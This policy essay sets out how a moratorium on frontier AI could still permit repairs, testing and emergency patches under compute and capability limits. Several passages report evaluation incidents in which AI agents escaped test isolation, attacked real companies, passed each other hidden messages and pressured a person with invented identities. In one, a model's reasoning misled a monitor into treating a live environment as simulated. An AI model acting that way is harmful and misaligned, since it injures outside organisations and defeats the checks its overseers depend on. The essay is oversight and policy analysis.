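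A factor of 4.7 is small compared with the gap between small open models and the frontier. Scaling up a model with 8 billion weights by that factor, for example, gives one with only about 38 billion. Some faults, such as swarms of agents attacking unrelated computers, may also appear only in more capable systems. A developer would still need permission to try a method on the frontier model, but could support the request with evidence from smaller models and ask for fewer runs.

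The ten faults were also easy to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks that are hard to supervise. In such tasks, AI agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, even without trying to deceive anyone. Developers might then be confident in a repair that had failed. Scher and colleagues likewise consider it irresponsible to rely on AI to solve alignment quickly.

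Even when such agents work well, they raise the purpose problem again. An agent that can find training data to lower a deception score could probably also look for data to raise a programming score, and the developer would only need to change the benchmark in its instructions. The search would involve many small training runs on small models, most of them far below any compute limit. A regulator could allow automated safety research on condition that the developer registers the agents' targets in advance and records every experiment, including failed ones.

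## Permitting red-teaming and capability evaluation

Most tests do not change a model's weights, so limits on retraining would not apply to them. Testing still needs its own rules under a moratorium. An evaluator has to build a more capable system than the one customers use to find out the most a model can do, and the tests produce material that a developer could train on. In the summer of 2026, some tests also led to attacks on real companies.

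### How far elicitation moves the scores

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls such a result a lower bound on capability, since the model may be able to do more. A failure proves much less, because the tester may have given the model too little time or the wrong tools, or the model may have been unlucky. A model that succeeds in 26% of attempts has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.74¹⁰).

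Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use on each task, which keeps tests affordable and comparable. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising these limits changes both models' measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. According to The Decoder, success rates rose by up to 25% in the institute's study of seven benchmarks, and newer models gained more than older ones.

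The effect can be larger in long attacks. AISI built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. The gain took no special skill, and AISI found no budget at which more tokens stopped helping. Repeated attempts also help. Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

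Better scaffolds also raise scores. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from Irregular, a security company that builds tests for AI developers, describes large gains on difficult private challenges that models had almost never solved. AISI puts the success rate on Irregular's hard tasks at roughly 60% after the scaffold change. The models had also improved, so better scaffolds explain only part of the gains.

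Fine-tuning can bring out still more capability, as it did for the s1 model in mathematics. It can also undo a safeguard. In October 2026 AISI reported on open protein models whose developers had filtered hazardous data out of the pre-training data. The filtering worked, but it might not survive fine-tuning. A tester barred from fine-tuning such a model would have overestimated the safeguard.

An evaluator who combines these methods may produce a system well above the model's capability baseline. A developer that kept this system running after the test and used it for AI research would have a better model without having retrained the one it sells.

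### How a test becomes training material

A test for an AI agent consists of a task, a sandbox in which the agent can act and a grader that scores the result. A reinforcement learning environment has the same parts. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it uses sandboxes for both testing and training. A developer can turn a test into training just by using the scores to update the model's weights.

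The best questions for measuring a model are often the best for training it. A regulator comparing two versions of a model wants questions that the original version answers correctly about half the time. Those questions are also the most useful for reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader, because a result is most informative when success and failure are equally likely. ExploitGym, a hacking test that OpenAI uses, has 898 tasks. Before July 2026, 198 of those tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, so pass-or-fail rewards on them would have taught the models nothing. The other 700 could have been used for training.

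Records of successful attempts are useful even without the sandbox, because a developer can fine-tune a model to imitate them. In July 2026, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs of its hacking tests. If 1% had succeeded, the company would have had 1,410 successful transcripts, more than the 1,000 examples in the s1 experiment. But Muennighoff and colleagues chose the s1 examples for variety, and a model would probably learn less from hundreds of solutions to the same few tasks.

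A developer can also train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on a test. This selects for whatever the test measures, even though no test transcripts enter the training data.

### Harm during a test

Evaluators often switch off a released model's protective filters to measure what the model can do without them. This is safe only if the model can't reach anything outside the test environment.

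In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. They were mostly looking for answers to the test. Agents that were supposed to work separately also found a way to leave each other messages, so one could use what another had discovered. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face but, according to OpenAI, did not affect OpenAI customers' data.

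The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up and that some took greater risks the longer they worked.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened in hacking tests built by an outside partner, Irregular. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model stopped its attack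 after identifying the target as real.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. After further study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 case, that model was willing to do severe harm about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Retraining may well have helped, but 30% is far too high for an evaluator to rely on a model's good behaviour instead of isolation.

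Government testers had the same trouble. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, during which agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access to match what a human attacker would have. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that, as of mid-August, the OpenAI case was the only reported hack in which a model had escaped from a closed test.

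### What a ban on evaluation would cost

A ban on all testing would deprive regulators of results like AISI's from December. A drafter who read only about these incidents might still propose one, which would go further than OpenAI's pause of some Astra testing in August.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then spent five months on a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, at $429. The institute's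 chief executive had expected the network to hold for much longer.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore do not show what a customer could do with the public versions, but network owners can learn from them what to prepare for. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their defences.

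A moratorium would stop new models from appearing, so there should be fewer jumps of this size. But a hard enough test can take months to build, and the models it is meant for may be in use long before it is ready. Regulators would therefore keep learning about existing models for some time after the halt began.

Test results can also be reassuring. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in one hacking test, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top category. Safeguards often depend on such results, and OpenAI based its stricter security for Astra on them in August. Under a moratorium, a regulator could not apply a limit on measured capability to a retrained model without testing it.

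### Who may test, and where

Anyone should be free to test a released model through the ordinary service with its safeguards on. Evaluators should need a licence to switch the safeguards off, fine-tune a copy or test an unreleased model, because a careless or dishonest evaluator could do a lot of damage with that access. Government institutes, outside companies and a developer's own testers could all hold a licence, as long as the developer's testers don't also train its models.

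Licensing would slow university researchers and small groups, who might find dangers that the usual testers overlook. A regulator could reduce the delay by reserving some licences for them and lending them a secure place to work. It should be suspicious of an evaluator that also sells training environments to the developer it assesses, and of staff who keep moving between a developer's testing and training teams.

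A drafter of isolation rules could start from the practices Anthropic has asked outside evaluators to follow since August. Evaluators run hacking tests in a sandbox that has no internet access by default, and they check this before each test. They first have the model try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Evaluators also confirm that every task has a solution, which matters given how the OpenAI agents behaved when stuck. They write boundaries in the prompt as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet, and avoid claims about the environment that may be false. A live monitor ends the run if the model breaks the rules.

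The monitor should watch network traffic as well as the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, the new live monitors caught them reliably. Another monitor, which reviewed the reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

Isolation takes time to set up and makes tests less realistic, since real attackers can download tools and look things up. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most testing, about two months after it discovered its incident. AISI now requires a justification for internet access, and a moratorium could do the same. Warning signs would include repeated requests for access on tasks that a model can solve offline, and a supposed misconfiguration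 that keeps recurring.

### How much compute and which copies

A cap on elicitation compute stops a test from becoming a way to run a stronger system indefinitely. Suppose testers give the imaginary model with 100 billion weights 100 long tasks, with ten attempts at each and 100 million tokens per attempt. At two operations per weight per token, that takes:

2 × 10¹¹ × 100 × 10 × 10⁸ = 2 × 10²² FLOP

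This is twice the 10²² FLOP that a compute ledger might allow for all retraining, so evaluation needs a separate allowance. Testers can use much less compute by trying each task with a small token budget first. A pass shows that the model can do the task, so only the failures need a larger budget. AISI used 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of hacking tests, and two recent models succeeded almost every time on even the longest tasks. If the model passed 80 of the 100 tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and testers reran only the other 20 with the full budget, the total would fall to 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

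Fine-tuning needs a tighter cap because it produces a new set of weights. A cap of 10²¹ FLOP would let testers fine-tune the imaginary model sixteen times on 100 million tokens each, but complete only an eighth of the reinforcement learning run on 10 billion tokens. They might therefore underestimate what a well-funded thief could do with stolen weights, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero gained its reasoning skill from a run of about 10²² FLOP. The regulator could occasionally carry out a larger run itself. Abuse would be likely if the "tasks" produced something the developer needed, such as code for its own products, or if spending continued long after the scores had settled.

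Evaluators should delete fine-tuned copies soon after they report, for example within 30 days, because criminals would value a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests and the developer would value one with better skills. But deletion can destroy evidence. Anthropic investigated why Mythos 5 had kept attacking by rerunning it from chosen points in the record with different evidence, which requires the exact weights. After an incident or a disputed result, the regulator should therefore take custody of the copy and keep it offline. OpenAI likewise quarantined the weights of the model behind most of the July attack.

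The loss to researchers is modest for routine tests. Another team checking a result would have to repeat the fine-tuning, but a run within the cap takes little compute. If a copy processes far more text than its tests require, or still answers requests after the report, someone is probably using it for other work.

### What happens to the records

The rule on training should cover the tasks, the graders and the transcripts, and should forbid developers from choosing between model versions based on their scores on hacking or other skills. But it has to let developers use what red-teamers find to repair their models, since they would otherwise have to leave known faults in place. OpenAI, for example, trains its browsing agent on attacks that succeeded against it.

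A drafter could let the developer train on the input that caused a failure, but not on the model's successful answer. If a red-teamer gets a model to write a working computer virus, the developer could train the model to refuse that request without training on the virus. This would make some research harder, particularly research on faults that appear only after the model has worked for hours, because researchers may need to train on long stretches of the model's own behaviour. They could apply for approval to do so. The regulator should suspect that test material has leaked into training if a retrained model does much better on the old test than on new questions of the same difficulty.

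Evaluators should still keep the records, but where the people who train models can't access them. Anthropic's first search in July missed the January 2026 incident, and the company found it in August only because it still had the transcripts. It then searched about 481 million records, including many from reinforcement learning, and found nothing else as serious.

Each evaluation should end in a report to the regulator. Without one, a developer could learn that its model was dangerous and not disclose it, or could repeat a test until it got the result it wanted. The report should give the token budget, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards, because a score means little without them. It should also state whether anyone checked that the successes were genuine, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

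Writing these reports takes researchers' time, and publishing them in full could help attackers. The regulator could receive the full report and release a summary that leaves out working attacks. Attacks on outsiders need a shorter reporting deadline. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and notified the affected organisations the following Monday, so three days seems achievable. To catch selective reporting, inspectors could compare the reports with the developer's computing records and require it to produce any rounds of tests it left out.

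## Approving changes, including emergency patches

A developer that finds a fault needs to know quickly whether it may start retraining, and the regulator needs a chance to stop a training run that is really development. US nuclear and medical device regulators both let companies make some changes to a licensed product without asking permission each time.

### From fault to release

The developer first classifies the change as "free", "notify", "approve" or "barred", according to what it alters and what the grader rewards. If two classes fit, the stricter one applies. Someone outside the training team should sign the classification, because people who want the training run to go ahead have a reason to choose a lenient class.

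For anything that isn't free, the developer then files a notice. A prompt change might need only a few lines. A notice for retraining should contain:

- the fault, with evidence such as incident records or a red-team report
- any repairs outside the weights that the developer tried, and why they were not enough
- a digital fingerprint of the starting weights
- the training data, and exactly what the grader rewards
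- the estimated compute, and the ledger total before and after the run
- the class the developer chose, with a written reason
- the tests for safety and capability, with pass marks fixed before training starts
- a plan for going back to the old version, naming who can order it and how long it would take

Attackers could use a notice about an unrepaired flaw to exploit the model, so the regulator should receive it through a secure channel and publish nothing about the flaw until the repair is in place.

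The developer can start notify work as soon as it has filed. Approve work needs permission before training and again before release, because testers can measure the result only after training. Under *Article IV* of the treaty draft's website version, the agency could demand copies of a model during a monitored run and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. But the article exempts runs below 10²² FLOP from oversight, and most repairs are far smaller, so a national regulator would need the same powers over small runs.

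Licensed testers then run the tests named in the notice on both the old and new versions. If the new version passes, the developer releases it to a small share of users first. If the developer serves 10 million conversations a day and the repair has a side effect in one conversation out of 10,000, a one-day trial on 1% of conversations would produce about ten cases, enough for an alert team to notice.

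The developer keeps the old version so that it can reverse the change. Storing it is cheap, since the imaginary model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes. Going back to an approved version should require only a report. But the old version still has the fault that prompted the repair, so the developer must also restore whatever filter or restriction was protecting it.

### What nuclear plants may change without asking

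The US rule 10 CFR 50.59 allows nuclear plant operators to make changes by default. According to eCFR's continuously updated online text of the rule, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator needs prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) only if a change would alter the technical specifications in its licence or meet one of eight criteria. Four criteria cover more than a "minimal" increase in how often accidents or malfunctions happen, or in how much harm they would do. Two cover accidents of a new type and malfunctions with a new result. The last two cover changes that would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, or depart from the method of analysis used to show that the plant was safe.

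An operator that makes a change without approval must write down why none of the criteria applies. It sends the NRC a brief description of its changes at least every 24 months, and keeps the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends.

Requiring a written reason would work well for AI. A developer that calls a run "refusal training" can later claim a misunderstanding, but a signed statement that the data contained no programming exercises is harder to explain away. The criterion on methods of analysis is also useful. A developer that wants to replace the tests used for its capability baseline should need approval, even if it says the new tests are better.

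The NRC has also addressed the risk that companies would call a change "maintenance" to avoid evaluating it. In the late 1990s, the nuclear industry's draft guidance on the rule would have excluded some maintenance from evaluation. Pietrangelo's *Resolution Status of NRC Nov. 3 Comments on Draft NEI 96-07* records the NRC's objection that an operator connecting new equipment to a safety bus, which supplies power to safety systems, could not skip the evaluation by calling the work maintenance on the bus.

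NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) introduced the word "minimal" when it rewrote the rule. Before that, an operator needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased" at all, which is hard to rule out for almost any change. A capability limit with no margin would create the same problem, because a test can never show that a gain is exactly zero.

The NRC's way of measuring small increases would not suit a moratorium, however. Operators compare each change with the plant as it is now, including earlier changes. The industry guidance that the NRC went on to endorse treats a rise in the calculated radiation dose from an accident as minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the remaining gap to the regulatory limit. If the limit is 25 rem (a unit of dose) and the calculated dose is 5, the first change can add 2 rem, the next 1.8, and so on. After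 ten changes the dose could reach 18 rem:

25 − 20 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 18

This is tolerable at a nuclear plant because the limit itself does not change. Nobody knows the level at which a model becomes dangerous, so its capability baseline has to stay fixed.

Nuclear engineers also have a detailed safety analysis for each plant and can calculate the effects of many changes in advance, but they still get some wrong. The San Onofre plant in California replaced its steam generators around 2010 and relied on 50.59 for most of the redesign, although each new generator had 377 more tubes than the old one. A tube leaked in January 2012, inspectors found unexpected wear in many others, and the owner permanently closed the plant the next year. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the agency for missing weaknesses in the owner's evaluation. AI developers are far worse than nuclear engineers at predicting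 the effects of a change, so a moratorium should use the developer's classification only to decide whether a run can start, and use tests to decide whether the result can be released.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices, including software that reads scans. Makers of AI devices want to retrain them as new data arrives, but a new application for each update would take too long. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains that under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA authorises future changes as part of the original application, so the maker can carry them out without submitting another. The FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

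Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, says a plan lists the changes the maker intends, describes the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects. A company whose software finds tumours on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new machines, and promise to release the update only if it finds at least as many tumours as before with no more false alarms. The plan does not cover an update that fails the agreed test or goes beyond the listed changes.

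Jailbreak repairs suit this arrangement because developers make them often and in much the same way. A developer could agree with the regulator on a standing plan for refusal training that caps each run at 100 million tokens, limits the data to attacks and refusals, and specifies a fixed set of tests. Twenty such runs on the imaginary model would take 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about an eighth of a ledger limit of 10²² FLOP. The regulator would review the plan once and then check the results. Plans should expire after perhaps a year, because better training methods would let a developer get more capability out of the same allowance.

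Medical plans usually exist to make the device better, whereas a plan under a moratorium needs to limit improvement as well as set a minimum standard for safety. A device also has a stated medical use, so the FDA can tell when an update would extend that use. People use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and a list of its uses would not show that refusal training had also made it better at hacking.

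### When a modified model counts as new

The EU AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider set out in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

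This definition depends on what a change does and whether anyone planned it, whereas the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models is a third of the original compute. The definition would cover a small training run with a large effect. However, a moratorium could not exempt every planned change, because a developer could plan to make its model more capable.

The American bills of late 2026 would also have to distinguish an updated model from a new one, although they are not moratoriums. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, serious enough to require an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are releasing the weights,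 letting customers fine-tune the model in a new way and adding a feature.

Under that definition, releasing a model's weights would count as a substantial modification even if the weights hadn't changed. Reinforcement learning that made the model much better at programming might not count if customers reached it through the same service as before. The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write more detailed criteria, which could cover such training. Until then, much would depend on the developer, whose published safety framework must describe how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

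Under the bill described by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a developer that substantially modified a frontier model would have to publish a transparency report before or when deploying it, but would not have to wait for approval. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day. This resembles a notify rule for a moratorium. The bill's examples would be a useful addition, since a rule that covered only changes to weights would miss the release of a dangerous model.

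Two further bills appeared in the first week of December, alongside a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, although the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

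Hashim and colleagues do not describe how MONITOR or SAFE would treat a released model that its developer then retrains. If MONITOR required a new licence for every change to the weights, even a small fix to a model's refusals would have to wait for approval alongside entirely new models. If the original licence covered all later versions, a developer could get one for a modest model and then make the model more capable without a new one. SAFE's testing before internal deployment would help a moratorium in either case, because without it a company could do its own research with a retrained version that failed the capability test.

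SAFE would also let the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI might be able to use that power to limit gains from retraining. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, while the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this authority as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The government could therefore shut down a dangerous model more than a year before the evaluators who would check its repair started work.

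### Emergency patches

Suppose attackers have found a jailbreak that makes a popular model produce usable malware, and the developer has a patch ready. The regulator could require its approval before the patch is deployed, allow deployment after a few days unless someone objects, or let the developer deploy immediately and have the regulator's own staff review the patch later.

Waiting costs the harm that attackers do each day, h, times the number of days, W. Acting at once risks releasing a bad patch. That cost is the chance of a bad patch, p, times the daily harm it does, d, times the days until someone notices and reverses it, r. If a review would always catch a bad patch, acting at once is better when:

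p × d × r < h × W

If an attack harms 200 people a day, waiting 30 days for approval would let it harm 6,000 people, and a three-day objection period would let it harm 600. If one patch in ten is bad, and a bad patch harms 1,000 people a day until the developer reverses it after three days, patching immediately would harm 300 people on average, fewer than either delay.

The answer changes if the developer can add a filter that stops 95% of the attacks, because waiting three days then leaves only 30 victims. Even if a hurried review caught just half of the bad patches, the total would be 180, still below 300. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer should first restrict accounts, switch off a tool, add a filter or go back to an earlier version. These steps can begin at once and often leave enough time for a short review of the retraining. The figures also show why only reversible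 changes should be made immediately. Nobody can withdraw weights once people have downloaded them, so r has no limit, and publishing a patched open-weight model should always require approval.

Nuclear regulation has an emergency exception of this kind. Under section 50.54(x) of the same federal regulations, a plant may depart from its licence when protecting the public requires immediate action and no adequate step within the licence is apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure, and the plant must notify the NRC within an hour if it departs from its technical specifications. *Article IV* has no equivalent for the large repairs that its agency would have to review.

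Companies would be tempted to treat minor problems as emergencies. When the US government paused some gain-of-function research, an exemption for urgent work eventually let almost half of the paused projects resume. A developer could exploit a similar exemption by waiting for a minor jailbreak and using it to justify a training run that also improved the model's programming ability.

A drafter can deter abuse of the emergency route. The developer should have to show evidence of a real attack or a published, working attack, and a named executive should certify that measures outside the weights are not enough. The training data should contain only the attacks and the desired responses. The developer should file a short notice within an hour of starting and a full one within a day. A separate allowance of 10²⁰ FLOP would cover one refusal training run on the hypothetical model, but it would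 also cover a run like s1, so the cap alone would not prevent abuse.

The most useful condition on an emergency patch is an expiry date. If the regulator has not approved the patched version within 14 days, the developer must return to the old weights behind a filter. A company that slipped in a capability gain would then have to withdraw it from customers after two weeks. The regulator could extend the period if it caused the delay, since an overworked office should not force a known flaw back into use.

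Testing does not have to delay an emergency patch by much. Testing both versions of the model on 1,500 short questions, with 10,000 tokens per answer, would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the compute for the refusal run. The developer could finish that check the same day and run the long agent tasks, which may take days, after release.

### Three cases

The purpose, compute and capability tests apply at different times. The purpose test determines whether a run may start, the compute test limits its size, and the capability test determines whether anyone may use the result. The following cases use a ledger limit of 10²² FLOP and a margin of 2 percentage points on a test where the original model scores 60%.

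| Change | Compute | Capability | Purpose | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New output classifier, deployed overnight | Passes | May appear to fail | Passes | Deploy at once and notify |
| Refusal training, 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, no measurable rise | Passes | Passes | Passes | Notify, then release |
| "Reliability" reinforcement learning, 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, coding score up 5 points | Passes | Fails | Depends on the grader | Do not release |

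Suppose the developer makes the new classifier by fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 100 million tokens of labelled conversations. That takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and adds nothing to the main model's ledger. The old filter wrongly blocked 5% of harmless programming tasks, and the new one blocks only 0.5%. A customer who tested the whole system would see its score rise from 57% to 59.7%, which is more than the margin. But the main model's fingerprint has not changed, so the gain comes entirely from fewer false alarms, which the testers can confirm by switching off both filters. The purpose test should therefore prevail. The notice should still report how many harmful requests each filter lets through, because the safeguard is weaker if the new classifier also blocks fewer of those.

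All three tests give the same result for the refusal training, at least at first. The developer files its notice, trains the model and releases it. But new refusals can hide a capability gain. Testers could check for this by removing refusals from copies of the model made before and after the repair, though doing so for every small repair would overload them. They could do it for a random tenth of these repairs and for any whose data looked odd.

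Even a harmless patch would eventually fail the compute test, because the ledger has room for only 166 such runs. The regulator should then grant more compute, provided that the latest version is still within the margin of the original model. The ledger limit is meant to prompt a closer look at the accumulated changes, and it would be perverse to leave a jailbreak unfixed because the developer had already fixed so many others.

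The "reliability" run produces the sharpest conflict. It fits within the ledger limit, but if the grader rewarded success at tasks, the run was illegal from the start. If the grader rewarded honest reports of failure, the developer could have obtained approval to train, and release would then depend on the capability test. With 1,500 questions given to both versions, and results that match as closely as usual after light retraining, the true gain is probably between 3.4 and 6.6 points, well outside the margin.

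The developer may reply that the extra points come from fewer needless refusals, and the testers should check this. If the gain remains after they remove the refusals from both versions, the capability test should prevail over the other two. The developer then deletes the new weights and keeps the old model in service. The 8 × 10²¹ FLOP stays on the ledger, so a second run of the same size would need special approval. A developer that expected this would try a much smaller run first.

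The decision is harder if the same run also fixed a serious fault, for example if the old agent deleted customers' files in 2% of tasks and the new one almost never does. The regulator could allow the new version for a limited time, with its reasoning budget lowered so that its coding score is no higher than before. The weights would still contain the coding improvement, and anyone able to raise the budget could restore it, so the developer should have to use that time to produce a narrower fix.

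## Checking that permitted work stays within its limits

The approval route relies on what a developer tells the regulator about its training data, grader and compute. Someone outside the company must be able to confirm that the developer is maintaining a model and not improving it. Most checks researchers have proposed for AI agreements are meant to detect very large training runs. They help less with maintenance, because a legal repair and an illegal improvement can use the same chips and software and similar amounts of compute.

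### Ledgers, notices and published figures

A regulator can check the arithmetic in a compute ledger. If an entry describes fine-tuning 100 billion weights on 100 million tokens, the run should take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the data centre's job records should show roughly the chip-hours needed for that. The change notice lists the data and the reward, so inspectors can compare both with the files the run used.

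An undeclared run is harder to find. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, performs about 10²⁴ operations in a month. A retraining allowance of 10²² FLOP is 1% of that, and the European Commission accepts errors of 30% in compute estimates, so an inspector could not find a missing run by subtracting the declared work from the cluster's total. If the developer did all its retraining on a separate cluster of 64 chips, the same 10²² FLOP would take about four and a half days, and an undeclared run of that length would leave an obvious gap in the schedule.

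Developers have also begun to publish figures about their work as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that, for the week of 13 to 20 July, the company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute and AI-driven research about 12%.

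Outsiders can also make rough estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the organisation estimates the compute that five leading developers use for research and for inference. According to press reports that Epoch AI used, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, and its revenue and profit margin implied another $2.7 billion for inference. Training therefore took about 60% of the two combined. If research had the same share of Anthropic's compute in July 2026, safety work received less than 4% of the total. Lifland and colleagues would start their required safety share at about 5%, although their definition of safety work may differ from Anthropic's.

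Under a moratorium, the share that goes to research should fall steeply, because maintenance needs much less compute than development. A company that still spent 60% on training could not plausibly claim to be only repairing old models. But these figures are too coarse to reveal a single improper run. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $14,000, or three millionths of what Anthropic spent on training in 2025.

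The figures on AI's role in research are also ambiguous. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own estimate. According to Wheatley, AI leads when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. If that share rose during a moratorium, the agents might be making models more capable or finding better ways to stop them from lying. An inspector would have to read the agents' instructions to find out which.

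### Evaluators, auditors and whistleblowers

People inside the company are in the best position to judge a run's purpose. Someone who can read the grader's code, the project plan and the team's messages can often tell whether a "reliability" run rewards honest reports or finished tasks. Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. It plans to bring them in from several organisations to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the published measurements. Amodei wrote in November that this work had begun, and he wants legislation to include them.

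A recent METR assessment gives some idea of what outsiders can learn. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The team reviewed training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

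METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so embedded evaluators might do better. Still, the range runs from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. A regulator would assess a particular repair more precisely by testing the old and new versions of the model. Evaluators would be more useful for finding out why the developer started the run and whether it kept other versions it never submitted for testing.

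President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's new term for AI) on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee that oversees them all (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

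According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed in early December to hire their auditors by 31 December. They are also supposed to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. They have set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

Amodei sees the accord as a step toward embedded evaluators, but the auditor has the narrower task of assessing whether a company's controls work. An auditor could approve a sound procedure for detecting capability gains without checking whether last month's refusal training had caused any. Under a moratorium, auditors should report to the regulator and choose for themselves which changes to examine.

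Resident inspectors would watch the hardware, and Scher and colleagues propose giving them continuous physical access to the chips at first. Inspectors could notice new cables between groups of chips, but would need training in machine learning to understand a grader. There would also need to be a limit on how long each inspector stays at a site, so that they don't grow too close to the staff they inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already sets such a limit for its resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

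Scher and colleagues would also use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce their restrictions on research. Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large programme than a small one. Suppose each person who knows about an illegal run has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 64% if 20 people know (1 − 0.95²⁰), but 23% if only five know. Fewer employees may know about a project when AI agents do much of the work, so developers should have to keep the agents' instructions and records for inspectors to read.

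### Chip registers and signs of training

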